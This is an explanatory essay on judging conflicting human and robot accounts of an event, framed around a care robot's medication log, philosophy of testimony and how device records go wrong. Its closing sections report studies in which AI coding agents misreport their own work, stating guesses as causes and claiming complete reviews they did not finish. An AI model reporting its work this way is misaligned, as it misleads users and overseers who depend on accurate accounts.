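# Whom to believe when a human and a robot give conflicting accounts

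## What it means for a person and a robot to disagree about an event

A human and a robot give conflicting accounts when their reports of the same event cannot both be true. Suppose a patient named Anna lives at home with a care robot that hands out her medicines and keeps a log, a stored record of its inputs, states and actions. The log lists her 4 pm pill as taken, but Anna says she did not take it. Her daughter, who was at work that afternoon, phones in the evening and hears both accounts. An "account" here is any report of what happened, including Anna's statement, the log entry and anything the robot says aloud when the daughter questions it. "Robot" is also meant broadly, because the same problem arises when an accounting system shows money missing and a clerk denies taking it.

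Philosophers and lawyers have long asked how to choose between human witnesses who contradict each other. Machines now commonly give accounts of events too. The International Federation of Robotics counted a record five million industrial robots operating in factories worldwide in 2025 (*Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, 2026) and almost 34.2 million consumer robots sold that year, most of them domestic (*Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, 2026). General household help is at an earlier stage. In results from September 2026, humanoid robots from the Californian company Figure completed 56% of their household-task trials in 30 unfamiliar homes (Market Business News, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*).

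### What the disagreement is about

Anna and the robot may disagree about whether she swallowed the pill at 4 pm. She either did or did not, and some of the evidence is independent of both accounts, such as the number of pills left in the box or a tablet under the armchair.

A disagreement about what a record contains is different from a disagreement about the event itself, and usually easier to settle. Suppose Anna insists that the entry on the robot's screen reads "dispensed", while her daughter has understood it to read "taken". Anybody can settle that by opening the log, and doing so may also resolve the original disagreement. If the entry reads "dispensed", the robot may have handed over the pill and Anna may have put it down and forgotten it, in which case both accounts are true.

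A person and a robot can also disagree about what to do. That evening, Anna wants to take the pill she believes she missed. Whether she should depends partly on what happened at 4 pm and partly on how harmful each mistake would be. If a missed dose is harmless and a double dose is dangerous, she should skip the pill even if she is probably right that she never took it. If a missed dose is dangerous and an extra one is harmless, she should take it even if the robot's log is probably right. So the daughter can sometimes know what to advise without knowing whom to believe, and following the robot's advice is poor evidence that a person believes its account.

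People move from one of these disputes to another without noticing, and experiments also mix them. In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) filmed a scene similar to Anna's, with a Furhat social robot as a family healthcare assistant. A fictional user comes home from a mindfulness session and asks the robot to add it to the training record. The robot does so, then says that it is 4 pm and time for the user's medication. The user remembers the scheduled time as 5 pm.

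The conflict is over a record, since the schedule either lists 4 pm or it does not. In some versions of the video, the robot backed up its reminder with system records that mentioned an iPad and the family's shared account. The conflict is also over whether the schedule is right, because another family member could have changed it. But the researchers first asked their 176 participants whether they would take the medication and, if so, at 4 pm or 5 pm. They asked what might explain the discrepancy only afterwards. A participant who chose 4 pm may have believed the robot, or may have thought that an hour's difference did not matter.

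### Anna's position and her daughter's

Anna and her daughter face the same two accounts from different positions. Anna is in a first-person conflict, in which the robot contradicts something that the person deciding remembers or perceives. Her daughter is in a third-party conflict, in which someone who did not witness the event must choose between a person's account and a machine's. Anna has her own evidence about the event, while her daughter has only the two reports and whatever she knows about where they came from.

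Anna's advantage is harder to assess than it looks. The Scottish philosopher David Hume opened *Of Miracles* (1748) with an argument that he admired and credited to the clergyman John Tillotson. According to this argument, nobody can have as much confidence in a report as in "the immediate object of his senses", and "a weaker evidence can never destroy a stronger". The argument is very strong for Anna at 4 pm, with the pill still in her hand. If the robot told her then that she had swallowed it, she would be right to ignore the robot.

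By evening, the mother has at most a memory of what happened to the pill. When she says "I did not take it", she may mean that she remembers leaving it on the table, or only that she doesn't remember taking it. In the second case she could easily have taken it, since a person who takes the same pill at the same hour every day may not form a distinct memory of it each time. The daughter's best first question is therefore which of the two her mother means.

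A more radical doubt about the distinction is that memory may itself be a kind of report, sent by an earlier self to a later one. Anna in the evening would then be judging between two reports, just as her daughter is. David James Barnett examined that idea in 2015, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* refers readers to him for the important differences between memory and testimony. One difference that matters a good deal here is that Anna does not have to wonder whether she is lying. She only has to consider whether she is mistaken, whereas her daughter has to consider both error and a fib told to avoid a scolding.

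The daughter has some advantages, since she has no memory to defend and can compare the two sources from outside. Hume's reasons for suspecting witnesses are still useful: they contradict each other, are few, have a doubtful character, have an interest in what they affirm, hesitate, or protest too much. Nearly all of these help her judge Anna, because she can hear hesitation on the phone and knows that her mother dislikes seeming forgetful, but very few help her judge the log, where a wrong entry looks as certain as a right one. She therefore has more ways to find fault with her mother than with the machine, which can bias her judgement before she knows anything about which of them is more often correct.

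The participants in the experiment by Wang and colleagues were somewhere between the two positions. The researchers asked them to take the user's perspective and filmed the scene from the user's point of view, but no participant had learned a medication schedule or had their own memory of 5 pm. They knew of the user's memory from the video, so they had a third party's evidence while imagining themselves in a first-person conflict. People with real memories at stake might decide differently.

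### Credibility, reliability, trust and deference

A source's credibility is how accurate and sincere a hearer thinks it is, so it depends on both the hearer and the source. A source's reliability is how often it is right about the kind of matter in question. Anna might not believe a very reliable log at all, yet believe a charming robot that is often wrong.

Most philosophers take trust to be reliance plus something more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* gives the example of a person who relies on an alarm clock, who may be disappointed when it breaks but cannot be betrayed by it. The possibility of betrayal distinguishes trust from mere reliance. On that view, Anna can trust her daughter but perhaps can only rely on her robot. The philosopher Karen Jones left open the possibility of trusting a robot. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology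 of Trust* reports her view that machinery can only be relied on, while agents "natural or artificial" can be trusted. Researchers who study robots use the word more loosely, though the questionnaire that Wang and colleagues used to measure trust in their robot let participants answer "Does Not Fit" when an item seemed not to apply to a robot.

Deference means adopting a source's report in place of one's own judgement, which goes further than giving the report a lot of weight. Philosophers disagree about whether deference is ever proper. Linda Zagzebski argues that when a real authority asserts something, the assertion replaces the hearer's other reasons. Jennifer Lackey and others reply that it should only be added to those reasons, as a very strong one. Lackey worries that Zagzebski's account could justify a person in believing an otherwise reliable pastor who declares women inferior to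 men. If Anna defers to the log, her memory of leaving the pill on the table no longer counts as evidence, but if she only gives the log great weight, a clear enough memory can still outweigh it.

### When a report justifies belief

In philosophy, testimony is a source's word, offered to others as a reason to believe something. A friend who mentions that the shop is shut is giving testimony. Whether a machine can testify is disputed, but theories of testimony were developed for a hearer in the daughter's position, who has been told about something she did not see. The theories disagree about what she needs before she is justified in believing it.

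Reductionists hold that a hearer needs independent reasons to believe a speaker. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her belief is justified only if she has positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, and those reasons must not ultimately rest on more testimony. She must also have no undefeated "defeater", meaning an unanswered reason to think the report false or unlikely to be true. The view descends from Hume, who thought that people believe witnesses only because experience has shown that witnesses' reports usually match the facts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* presents the reasoning as an inference: this person is telling me something, and she or people like her have generally been right about such things, so she is probably right now.

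A reductionist would therefore ask the daughter what she has checked for herself. She has decades of experience with her mother, but she needs to know how accurate Anna has been about her medicines lately, not just whether Anna is generally honest. She may never have checked the log at all. The manufacturer's accuracy figure is itself testimony, so her reasons can't rest on it alone. If she has counted the pills on her Sunday visits and they matched the log, she has some reason to believe it. If she has never counted them, the reductionist would advise her to do so rather than believe either the log or her mother without checking.

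Critics say that reductionism asks too much of listeners. A traveller who gets directions to a hotel from a stranger seems entitled to follow them, though she knows almost nothing about him. A three-year-old learns from her parents without being able to check their track record. Social psychologists have also found evidence that people are bad at telling when a particular statement is false, so a theory that requires this skill would leave people with very few justified beliefs based on testimony. Some reductionists answer that the context of a conversation usually supplies more reasons for trust than the critics allow, even with strangers. That answer is weaker for a robot in its first week in the house, because the family has not had time to observe it.

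Anti-reductionists hold that a hearer has a presumptive right to believe what people tell her, and loses it only when she has an undefeated reason to think the report false or unlikely to be true. They follow the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, who pointed out that if people learned to believe others from experience, they would believe more readily as they gained experience. But children believe most readily when they know least. Reid concluded that readiness to believe is innate, and that experience then restrains it.

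If the daughter had spoken only to Anna, an anti-reductionist would let her believe Anna without further enquiry. But she has also seen the log, which gives her a reason to doubt Anna, and Anna's denial gives her a reason to doubt the log. Trusting by default doesn't settle which of the two to believe, so she has to look for evidence that removes one of the reasons for doubt. If the robot lost power that afternoon, the log is no longer a reason to doubt Anna, and the daughter can again believe her by default. If Anna rang at five to say she had just taken her pill, that call is a further reason to doubt her evening denial.

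When the two accounts directly conflict, the daughter has to do much the same work under either school, so the theoretical dispute matters less than it does for a single unopposed report. The two positions had already moved closer in some of the literature. Elizabeth Fricker, a reductionist, accused her opponents of licensing gullibility because they did not require hearers to watch a speaker for signs of untrustworthiness. Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson replied that an anti-reductionist can accept that requirement. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is not immediately obvious that anything beyond the label still divided them.

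A low error rate in the robot's log helps the daughter only if she has some way of knowing about it. Some philosophers, called reliabilists, hold instead that testimony justifies belief when the processes behind it are reliable, whether or not the hearer can tell. On this view, she would be justified in believing the log if it is in fact almost never wrong. Barnett's counterexample is a driver who hears about one road from Rebecca, who is reliable, and about another from Umar, who is not, and has no reason to prefer either of them. It seems absurd that the driver should be justified in believing Rebecca and not Umar. The objection looks sound, and it is stronger when the two sources contradict each other. If the daughter does know both error rates, she can calculate how far to believe each account.

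The schools still disagree about how much trust a machine deserves at the start. Reid's case for default trust rests on human nature: people tend to tell the truth, tend to believe what they hear, and have some sense of when not to. None of that obviously applies to a log. In Lackey's best-known counterexample to default trust, someone finds a notebook dropped by aliens. It appears to be in English and to record that hungry tigers ate some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no reason to doubt the notebook and none to believe it, and Lackey thinks it would be irrational to accept its contents. Defenders of default trust can answer that they would accept them. A care robot is less foreign than an alien, but a family that has just unpacked one is in something like the finder's position. If default trust applies only to people, Anna's word deserves some trust from the start, but the log deserves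 none until somebody has checked it.

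## Whether a robot's report is testimony or an instrument reading

Whether the log deserves default trust depends partly on whether an entry like "taken, 4 pm" is testimony or an instrument reading, meaning an output that people believe because the device tracks the facts. If it is testimony, the daughter has two witnesses who disagree, but if it is a reading, she has one witness and something more like a thermometer. Philosophers first argued about this question using the examples of station announcements and talking phones, and more recently chatbots.

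### Why most philosophers reserve testimony for people

Elizabeth Fricker holds that thermometers and fuel gauges do not testify, any more than tree rings testify to the age of a tree. *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (Freiman and Miller, 2020), a survey of the debate, calls this the standard view. *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (Freiman, 2024) traces it to assumptions about intention, responsibility and trust.

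People who tell somebody something usually mean to inform them. Jennifer Lackey, who excludes devices from testimony, points out that persons have intentions, desires, goals and motives. When Anna says "I did not take it", she wants her daughter to believe her, whereas the robot writes an entry because a sensor tripped. But Lackey's definition of testimony also covers communication that a hearer reasonably takes as informative, whatever its author intended. Readers can learn things from Sylvia Plath's diaries, published after her death, that she never meant to tell them.

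Speakers also answer for the truth of what they assert. Sanford Goldberg observes that when a computer gives out false information, people blame the programmer or their own use of the program, but not the computer. He concludes that what somebody believes from a thermometer is only as well supported as her own grounds for relying on it, such as its track record or her reasons for trusting the manufacturer. Somebody who believes another person can also depend on that person's grounds. If Anna clearly remembers leaving the pill on the table, her memory helps to support her daughter's belief. But if the log is like a thermometer, the daughter has only her own grounds for believing it.

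Trust, unlike reliance, can also make blame appropriate. The daughter could reasonably resent her mother for lying, but it would make little sense for her to resent a log for being inaccurate.

Automated announcements are awkward for the standard view. Fricker calls them "fake testimony", yet she accepts that a traveller who learns that a machine announced her flight keeps all her grounds for believing the departure time. Fricker thinks this is because the announcement relays what is known. That explanation works at an airport, where the airline's staff know when the plane leaves. It doesn't cover Anna's log, because nobody but Anna was in the room at 4 pm and the robot had no human knowledge to relay.

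### Wheeler's case that some robots testify

Wheeler (2020), in *Reliabilism and the Testimony of Robots*, starts from reliabilism. A good thermometer and a truthful friend are both reliable, so something else must distinguish testimony from an instrument reading. Wheeler's answer is that only testifiers can deceive. Engineers can design some robots to deceive, so some robots can testify.

On this account, the ability to deceive matters because it makes sense to trust a source, rather than just rely on it, only if the source could have misled its hearer. Freiman and Miller report that Wheeler also cites experiments in which people played games with robots and treated the deceptive ones as they would human players. Ganapini (2021), in *Reliabilism and the Testimony of Robots (Research Summary)*, explains the social side of the argument, which is that if people come to regard robots as honest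 or deceitful, robots may become testifiers in practice.

Wheeler also replies to the standard reasons. Lackey herself allows that a creationist teacher can testify to the theory of evolution without believing it, and that an eavesdropper can learn from a speaker who never meant to inform him, so a testifier seems to need neither the belief nor the intention. Against Goldberg, Wheeler imagines a burglar, Jim, who sells a stolen diamond to a trader, Jill. Jim is guilty of theft and Jill of trading in stolen goods, but a buyer whom Jim had fooled would be guilty of nothing. Wheeler argues that the rules for speakers are likewise separate from the rules for believers, and that only the rules for believers determine whether a hearer's belief is justified. The fact that nobody can hold a robot to the rules for speakers would then not prevent it from testifying.

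The diamond analogy supports Wheeler's argument less than it seems to. In many legal systems, the innocent buyer has done no wrong but does not own the diamond. Likewise, a daughter who blamelessly believes a bad report may lack something that a good speaker would have given her.

The appeal to deception has a similar weakness. In 1973 Bernard Williams argued that when a machine prints something at odds with its internal state, it has broken down rather than lied. Philip Nickel replied that designers can make a machine depart from the truth on purpose. Call centres may play callers an invented place in the queue, and car makers set speedometers to show more than the true speed. But few people would say that a speedometer testifies, and these cases are easier to describe as designers using machines to deceive people. Suppose the maker of Anna's robot had programmed it to record "taken" whenever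 the pillbox opened, so that patients appeared to follow their prescriptions. The company would have lied to the family, and it would be pointless to question the robot about its motives. Weng Hong nevertheless thinks, in *How is "AI testimony" possible?* (2026), that an argument from deception is enough to establish AI testimony and that a halfway category is unnecessary.

### Quasi-testimony and AI-testimony

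Freiman and Miller think the deception test excludes too much, so they defend a category between testimony and instrument reading, which they call "quasi-testimony". If an airport employee makes an assertion by reading out a gate change, it seems arbitrary to deny that a computer does too when it announces the change in the same words over the same loudspeaker. A machine's linguistic output counts as quasi-testimony if its makers designed it to resemble human testimony closely enough and if it conforms to an accuracy norm taken from, or similar to, the one for human speakers in that setting. The date stamp on a photograph qualifies because people read it as they would a person's statement of when the picture was taken, but the photograph itself and an ECG trace do not.

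Anna's robot probably produces both kinds of output. The line "taken, 4 pm" is quasi-testimony, but the raw signal from a weight sensor under the pillbox is not. The daughter can use the signal to test the line. (The legal scholar Andrea Roth has made a related proposal for some machine evidence in court.)

Freiman and Miller list four ways in which machines still differ from human speakers:

- Machines do not make playful assertions, such as a flight attendant's warning that smokers will have to leave the aircraft immediately.
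- They follow scripts and cannot easily change context.
- They make different mistakes, and small errors of input can lead to enormous errors of output.
- They lack moral worth.

The paper predicted that these differences would last as long as the machines were digital and ran code. Language models fit that description, but they already joke and move between subjects, so the prediction has failed for the first two differences. The difference in errors has held up better and matters more in a dispute. The paper's example is a driver whose card was charged 81 billion dollars for a tank of petrol, a figure that any cashier would have questioned. The daughter has spent her life learning how people misremember, but that is a poor guide to how a log goes wrong.

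Freiman's later paper proposes the concept of "AI-testimony" and sets three conditions for it. The output must state a proposition or allow the hearer to infer one. An AI must generate it and an algorithm must deliver it, with no other person directly involved. The hearer must experience it much as she would a human's testimony, which is a matter of degree. A defibrillator's recorded instructions do not meet these conditions, and neither does a phone that reads out a brother's text message. A virtual assistant that looks up the number of vaccine doses and reports it does, as would Anna's robot if it composed and spoke the sentence "Your mother took her pill at four".

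Freiman leaves intention, responsibility and trust with the people and institutions behind the machine. His formal definition adds that the hearer gains knowledge if the three conditions hold and the proposition is true. It does not require the machine to be reliable, which looks like a mistake. By this definition, a robot that marked every dose as taken would give the daughter knowledge on each day that Anna happened to take her pill, even though it would have reported the same thing if Anna had thrown the pill away.

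Bell (2026) objects in the master's thesis *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* that new categories of this kind do little to show when people should believe an AI. Bell proposes reasoning about an AI as if it were a human testifier, except where the two differ in a way that matters to the question. A layperson can choose between two human experts by comparing their track records and looking for bias, and can choose between two AI systems in the same way. Sincerity, however, has no counterpart in the machine. On this approach, the daughter could compare her mother's track record with the robot's, as she would for two human witnesses, but she should not wonder whether the robot is hiding embarrassment.

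### Classifying the belief by how the hearer treats the report

Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, asks how the hearer treats a machine's output rather than what the machine is. A hearer who takes the output at face value treats the source as a testifier, while one who reads it as a sign of something else treats the source as an instrument. Iizuka's example is a house clock set ten minutes ahead to avoid being late. When it shows 1:55, the owner, who knows about the setting, correctly believes that it is about 1:45. The clock doesn't have to be right, but it has to be stable, meaning that its output always bears the same relation to the facts. Nobody could learn the time from a clock that was sometimes five minutes slow and sometimes four hours fast.

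This distinction can resolve a conflict. Suppose the daughter learns that the robot records "taken" whenever the lid of the pillbox opens. If she takes the entry to mean that her mother took her pills, she has to reject either the log or her mother's account. If she reads it as "the lid opened at 4 pm", she can believe both.

She could likewise hear her mother's "I did not take it" only as a sign that Anna's memory is getting worse. Iizuka points out that treating people's statements this way can fail to respect them as fellow knowers, whereas nobody owes current AI systems the same respect. The daughter may have good medical reasons to hear Anna that way, but she ought to have them before she does so. To reinterpret the log, she needs only evidence about how the robot works.

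A hearer who does take reports at face value can still filter them. Iizuka models this with two numbers: *a*, the share of the source's reports that are true, and *b*, the chance that the hearer judges any given report correctly. The probability that a report she accepts is true is then

*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

Suppose *a*, the share of reports that are true, is 60%, and *b*, the hearer's chance of judging a report correctly, is 90%. Out of 100 reports she accepts 54 of the 60 true ones and 4 of the 40 false ones, so about 93% of what she believes is true. If *b* is only 50%, the figure falls to 60%, the same as if she had accepted every report. A bare log entry gives a hearer very little to judge it by, so the daughter is probably nearer the second case. Iizuka adds that people may also filter badly when a machine seems human to them.

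### The testimony gap

In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) reach a more severe conclusion than the standard view. They start from the near-consensus that nobody can hold a machine morally responsible. They explain this by arguing that blame makes sense only where people can imagine remorse and punishment, which people recognise through expressive faces and bodies that machines lack. They say their argument works equally well for readers who reject machine responsibility for other reasons.

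The next premise comes from the American philosopher Robert Brandom, who treats assertion as an act that commits the speaker to defending the claim with reasons and acting consistently with it. His example is a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but makes no move to leave. The child does not grasp what the words commit a speaker to and so cannot really mean them. If assertion requires responsibility and machines cannot be responsible, then machines cannot assert anything, and their outputs are worthless as evidence unless a human vouches for them.

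Sparrow and Flenady think people rarely notice this gap because somebody has usually vouched for the machine already. If that person's claim turns out to be false, "the machine said so" is an excuse, not a justification. On this view, Anna's dispute is really with whoever vouches for her robot's log, not with the robot.

The claim that an output is worthless without someone to vouch for it is too strong, for a reason found in the paper itself. Brandom describes a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red" at red things, and he accepts that a listener may therefore infer that something red is nearby. Sparrow and Flenady compare AI outputs to the parrot and accept the inference too. So if the daughter's Sunday pill counts have always matched the log, today's entry is evidence that Anna took her pill, even if the manufacturer has gone bankrupt and nobody else will vouch for it. Sparrow and Flenady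 could reply that the daughter is now vouching for the log. But if vouching includes any well-founded reliance, their argument shows only that she needs grounds for relying on the log, which Goldberg had already said about thermometers. Sparrow and Flenady accept in their conclusion that it may be enough for a person with a record of sound judgement to have observed the machine working reliably.

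Another difficulty is that the argument also applies to some people. If Anna had advanced dementia, her family would not hold her fully responsible for what she said, so her denial would count only to the extent that somebody had measured how often her denials were right. Most people would resist that conclusion, because she may still be telling her daughter what she remembers. Sparrow and Flenady could answer that responsibility comes in degrees. Even so, her sincere memory seems to matter more here than her responsibility, which favours the standard view's emphasis on intention.

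The paper is more persuasive about accountability. When a log is wrong, families and employers may blame someone who never made the claim and could not have checked it, such as a nurse who countersigns a month of entries.

### Language models as testifiers

Sparrow and Flenady also hold that AI outputs have no conceptual content. Stone and Stojnić (2026) disagree in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*. They argue that when the chatbot Claude produces the sentence "Madrid is the capital of Spain", the sentence has its ordinary meaning, and that this requires no mental states or intentions in the machine. If they are right, the word "taken" in a log also has its ordinary meaning, so the entry can be false and can contradict Anna, whether or not anybody has asserted it.

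Output can be meaningful without being testimony, and several papers from 2026 argue that language models are not testifiers. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a model trained on text inherits the products of human testimony without taking responsibility for anything. It predicts that models will preserve the general features of a practice more consistently than the identity of a source, its provenance or the evidence against it. People often need those details to settle a dispute. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) uses Brandom's theory to argue that people assess a model's outputs and track what follows from them, while the model does no such tracking itself.

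Other philosophers are more open to artificial speakers, and talks at UC Irvine's *Epistemology of AI Conference* (2026) covered several of the options. Peter Graham examined an argument by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever that chatbots have minds and perform full speech acts. John Greco compared models of AI as an instrument, an agent, an extension of the user and part of a group, and suggested that different technologies may need different models. Ted Mark proposed that a language model can report what some expert would say in reply to a question. That could apply to a care robot explaining the usual dose of a medicine, since a pharmacist would have an answer, but not to one reporting what happened to Anna's pill, because no outside expert knows.

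According to *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026), users treat AI systems' statements about facts as testimony, as they would a human's, but dismiss what the same systems say about their inner states.

### Checking a device and questioning a speaker

Whether the daughter treats a report as an instrument reading or as testimony affects what she does next. If she suspects a faulty reading, she can test the device by opening the pillbox, leaving the pill inside and checking what the log records, and she can repeat the test as often as she likes. She cannot repeat her mother's afternoon to check testimony, but she can ask what Anna remembers doing with the pill, and the answer may lead her to look under the armchair.

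The daughter can ask a talking robot how it knows that Anna took the pill, and it will probably give a fluent answer. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst 2026) sets out two conditions for treating a machine's statement about itself as evidence: the statement must refer to that machine, and the state it reports must have caused the statement. An answer drawn from the robot's stored camera record could meet both conditions, but a plausible sentence about what care robots usually see would not. The daughter must check the device to find out which kind of answer she got. Courts face a similar problem with chatbot opinions. According to HKU Law's (2026) summary of an article on Chinese evidence law, the prevailing reason for excluding these opinions is the lack of cross-examination. The article itself would exclude them as testimony because a chatbot has no moral motivation.

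Whether a report is testimony or an instrument reading also affects who is responsible if it is false. If Anna's denial is false, she is responsible, and she deserves more blame for a lie than for a lapse of memory. Goldberg divides responsibility differently for instruments. When a father reads 38.2°C on a thermometer, its makers have vouched for its general accuracy, but he alone is responsible for relying on that reading. Freiman and Miller reply that a human messenger's responsibility can be limited as the makers' is, since a boy who carries a message across town is responsible only for delivering it correctly.

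Freiman describes responsibility for AI-testimony as a problem of "many hands". The people responsible for Anna's log could include the sensor's supplier, the programmers, the company that sold the robot and the daughter who filled the pillbox. Even if the company accepted all the blame, that might not put everything right. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that an assertion creates a commitment to the particular hearer, and that treating a chatbot as somebody's proxy does not create that commitment. The company could therefore compensate Anna even if nobody had owed her a reason when the log contradicted her that evening.

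The views differ in practice mainly over a report that nobody has challenged. The daughter could accept such a report unchecked only if robots testify and default trust extends to them. Once Anna has denied taking the pill, the difference mostly disappears, because on every view the daughter needs to know what had to happen inside the robot for the word "taken" to appear.

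## How a robot's account is produced and where errors enter

Suppose that the lid of Anna's pillbox contains a switch. When the switch opens at 4 pm, the robot's software converts the signal into the word "taken", attaches a time and a name, and stores the entry. Somebody may edit the entry later, and in the evening the robot composes a sentence about it for Anna's daughter. A mistake can enter at any of these steps, and different mistakes leave different traces. The closest evidence on how often they happen comes from pill bottles with electronic caps that record the time of each opening. Researchers have used such bottles in more than 750 papers, according to *Is There a Threshold for Medication Adherence?*

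### From the lid to the log

The switch rarely fails. In *Examining assumptions regarding valid electronic monitoring of medication therapy*, Denhaerynck, Schäfer-Keller and colleagues (2008) followed 250 kidney transplant patients in Switzerland for three months, and only one cap malfunctioned. Caps can miss an opening if the patient puts them back too quickly, and a flat battery leaves the same gap in the record as a forgotten pill. To tell these apart, some dispensers send a daily "heartbeat" signal. The dispenser in *Feasibility, acceptability and validity of electronic adherence monitoring among adolescents in Zimbabwe* sent its battery life and signal strength every day, whether or not anybody had opened it. If a heartbeat arrived but no record of an opening did, the lid probably stayed shut.

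Anna's log has an entry, so her daughter should look for a fault that could have added one. A damaged switch, for example, may register openings that never happened. When patients told Denhaerynck and colleagues that they had dropped a cap, the researchers searched that cap's data for extra recordings.

Inferring "pill taken" from "lid opened" leads to errors more often. In the same study, 155 patients (62%) reported that their openings had not always matched what they swallowed. People open a bottle by mistake, take out several doses to carry in a pocket, or show the device to friends. But most of these patients' openings may have been accurate. A patient on two doses a day opens the bottle about 180 times in three months, so if mismatches occurred at random, about one in every 185 openings would be enough for 62% of patients to have at least one. The true rate may be higher, because patients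 who miss doses also tend to keep poor notes. Still, studies that compared openings with drug levels in blood plasma found 97% agreement, and *Is There a Threshold for Medication Adherence?* concludes that people seldom open the box without taking the drug.

When this error occurs, the lid has been opened but the pill is still in the box. A device that counts pills would catch it. Wallace, Ganna and Aparasu (2025), in *Validation of the Sensal Health MyAide Smart Dock Medication Adherence Device*, tested a dock meant to record how many pills leave the bottle, though with only three people acting as patients. Such a dock would still count a pill as removed if it was dropped under the armchair and never swallowed. Some manufacturers have put a sensor inside the pill that sends a signal from the stomach.

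Software can also wrongly infer a missed dose when nobody opens the lid. In *Measuring adherence to antiretroviral therapy in northern Tanzania*, six patients had gaps of more than three days in their records. Three had left the bottle at home while travelling, two because they feared theft. Two others had come late to collect their medicine, so the researchers accepted those gaps as real.

Somebody has to decide which dose a time stamp belongs to. *Age differences in routine formation* counted openings between midnight and 4 am as part of the previous day. For openings between 4 and 5 am, it considered whether the participant usually got up early. A robot that followed the calendar would assign a pill that Anna took at half past midnight to the next day, so the log would show one day without a pill and perhaps two pills the day after. The clock can also be wrong, for instance after a power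 cut. Every entry is then off by about the same amount, and the daughter can find the error by comparing one entry with an event whose time she knows.

A switch in a lid also cannot show who opened it. The Tanzanian patients usually opened their bottles twice a day, and the occasional third opening tended to be on a clinic day, when they had the bottle refilled. If Anna's daughter fills the pillbox on Sundays, the robot may record a dose each time. Entries that cluster around someone's visits are a sign of this error.

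Storage can lose an entry or duplicate it. *Medication Adherence Behavior Assessed Using a Digital Bottle Cap* (Nowojewski, Elizarova and colleagues, 2026) analysed a trial of heart attack patients whose bottle caps sent a record of each opening to a central server over a mobile network. A home robot that did the same could lose an entry whenever the connection failed. The entry may still be in the robot's own memory, so the daughter should compare the robot's records with the server's. Duplicates can arise when a device has two ways of recording one event. In *Feasibility, acceptability, and user perspective of a next-generation wrist-worn receiver*, a wristband detected each digital pill that a participant swallowed, and participants could add an intake by hand if they thought the system had missed it. Two entries a few seconds apart might therefore mean one pill. The researchers kept automatic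 and manual entries separate, and settled discrepancies by asking the participant and checking the wristband's data.

Later edits are harder to notice because an edited entry may look like any other. In 733,490 days of records from 2,429 patients, Nowojewski and colleagues counted a day as adherent if the patient had opened the bottle at least once. When a patient opened it several times in a day, they kept the first opening and labelled the others "off-schedule use". That suited their purpose, but anyone who saw only the daily yes or no could not tell a patient who took two pills from one who took one. Accounting records pass through similar steps, which is partly how the British Post Office's Horizon system came to show shortfalls that did not exist.

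Denhaerynck and colleagues asked patients to write down every mismatch, then adjusted the data to fit the notes. This probably made the data more accurate, but it also put the patient's account into the machine's record. If Anna's robot let her correct its entries and she had changed this entry to "not taken", the fact that the record matched her account would add no evidence beyond her word. Her daughter could tell that this had happened only if the log kept the original entry beside the correction, with the time and the name of whoever made it.

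### Records, inferences and narratives

By the evening, the robot can give the daughter three kinds of account: the raw record that the switch opened at 16:00:12, the inference "taken", and a narrative such as "Your mother took her pill at four with her tea, as usual". Anna's denial contradicts the inference and the narrative, but not the raw record.

Errors in a robot's spoken summary are easiest to find by checking each part against the log. Suppose the summary is "She took her four o'clock pill with tea, as usual." If no sensor recorded tea, the robot's software added it because tea often goes with a four o'clock pill. "As usual" may be accurate, but it only gives information about other days. If the log entry for the pill is "probably taken", the word "took" leaves out the doubt.

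*On Robots with Reasoning Capabilities and Human-like Appearance and Behaviour*, by Salvini, Pattinson and colleagues, gives a hypothetical example of a helpful account, in which a delivery robot explains that it slowed down to avoid a pedestrian who "suddenly stepped onto the crosswalk". This account mixes a raw record, an inference and a story. The drop in speed is a raw record. The robot inferred from its camera that the obstacle was a pedestrian. "Suddenly" is part of the story, and it moves some of the blame from the robot to the pedestrian. An investigator would want to know how many seconds passed between the pedestrian first appearing on camera and the robot braking.

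### Why a fluent explanation can be wrong about the cause

If the daughter asks the robot why it recorded "taken", she will get a post-hoc explanation, meaning one generated after the action, which may not reflect the action's cause. In this example, a simple rule writes "taken" whenever the lid opens, but a separate part of the software, a language model, answers her question. The model receives her words, perhaps with the day's log, and produces a plausible reply, such as that the robot watched Anna put the pill in her mouth. Unless the designers gave the model access to the rule, it cannot base its reply on the rule, and a wrong reply would sound as fluent as a correct one.

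Salvini and colleagues warn that a robot's spoken testimony in court could have the same defect. Language models can also misdescribe how they reached an answer, even when they have no incentive to deceive, according to earlier research cited in *Beyond fabrication* (2026).

An example from software work shows how a guess can be reported as a cause. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that was trying to find out why an application played no sound. A helper program had suggested that one component might not be receiving audio. The agent's final report stated as fact that this component carried no audio data and that this caused the silence. Neither the earlier records nor later checks isolated the component as the cause.

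The daughter can test the robot's explanation by asking the robot for a prediction. Salvini and colleagues expect robots to learn to answer "what if" questions, so before she tests the pillbox with the pill left inside, she could ask the robot what the log will show. If it answers "not taken" and the log then shows "taken", its explanation of its own record was wrong, however reasonable it sounded. A correct prediction would be some evidence for the explanation, though the robot might reach the right answer for another reason.

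### How often AI agents misreport their own work

Most measurements of false reports by AI concern coding agents, which write and run software on their own and then tell the user what they did. These agents are convenient to study because researchers can compare their reports with a transcript of their commands.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review collections of files, for example to check a billing service for security faults. All the files fitted within each model's working memory. The researchers used a generous standard, counting a file as covered if even one line unique to it appeared in the transcript. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent still left at least one file uncovered. Of the final reports from those runs, 52.8% claimed a complete review, another 27.5% did not mention the gap, and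 about a fifth admitted it.

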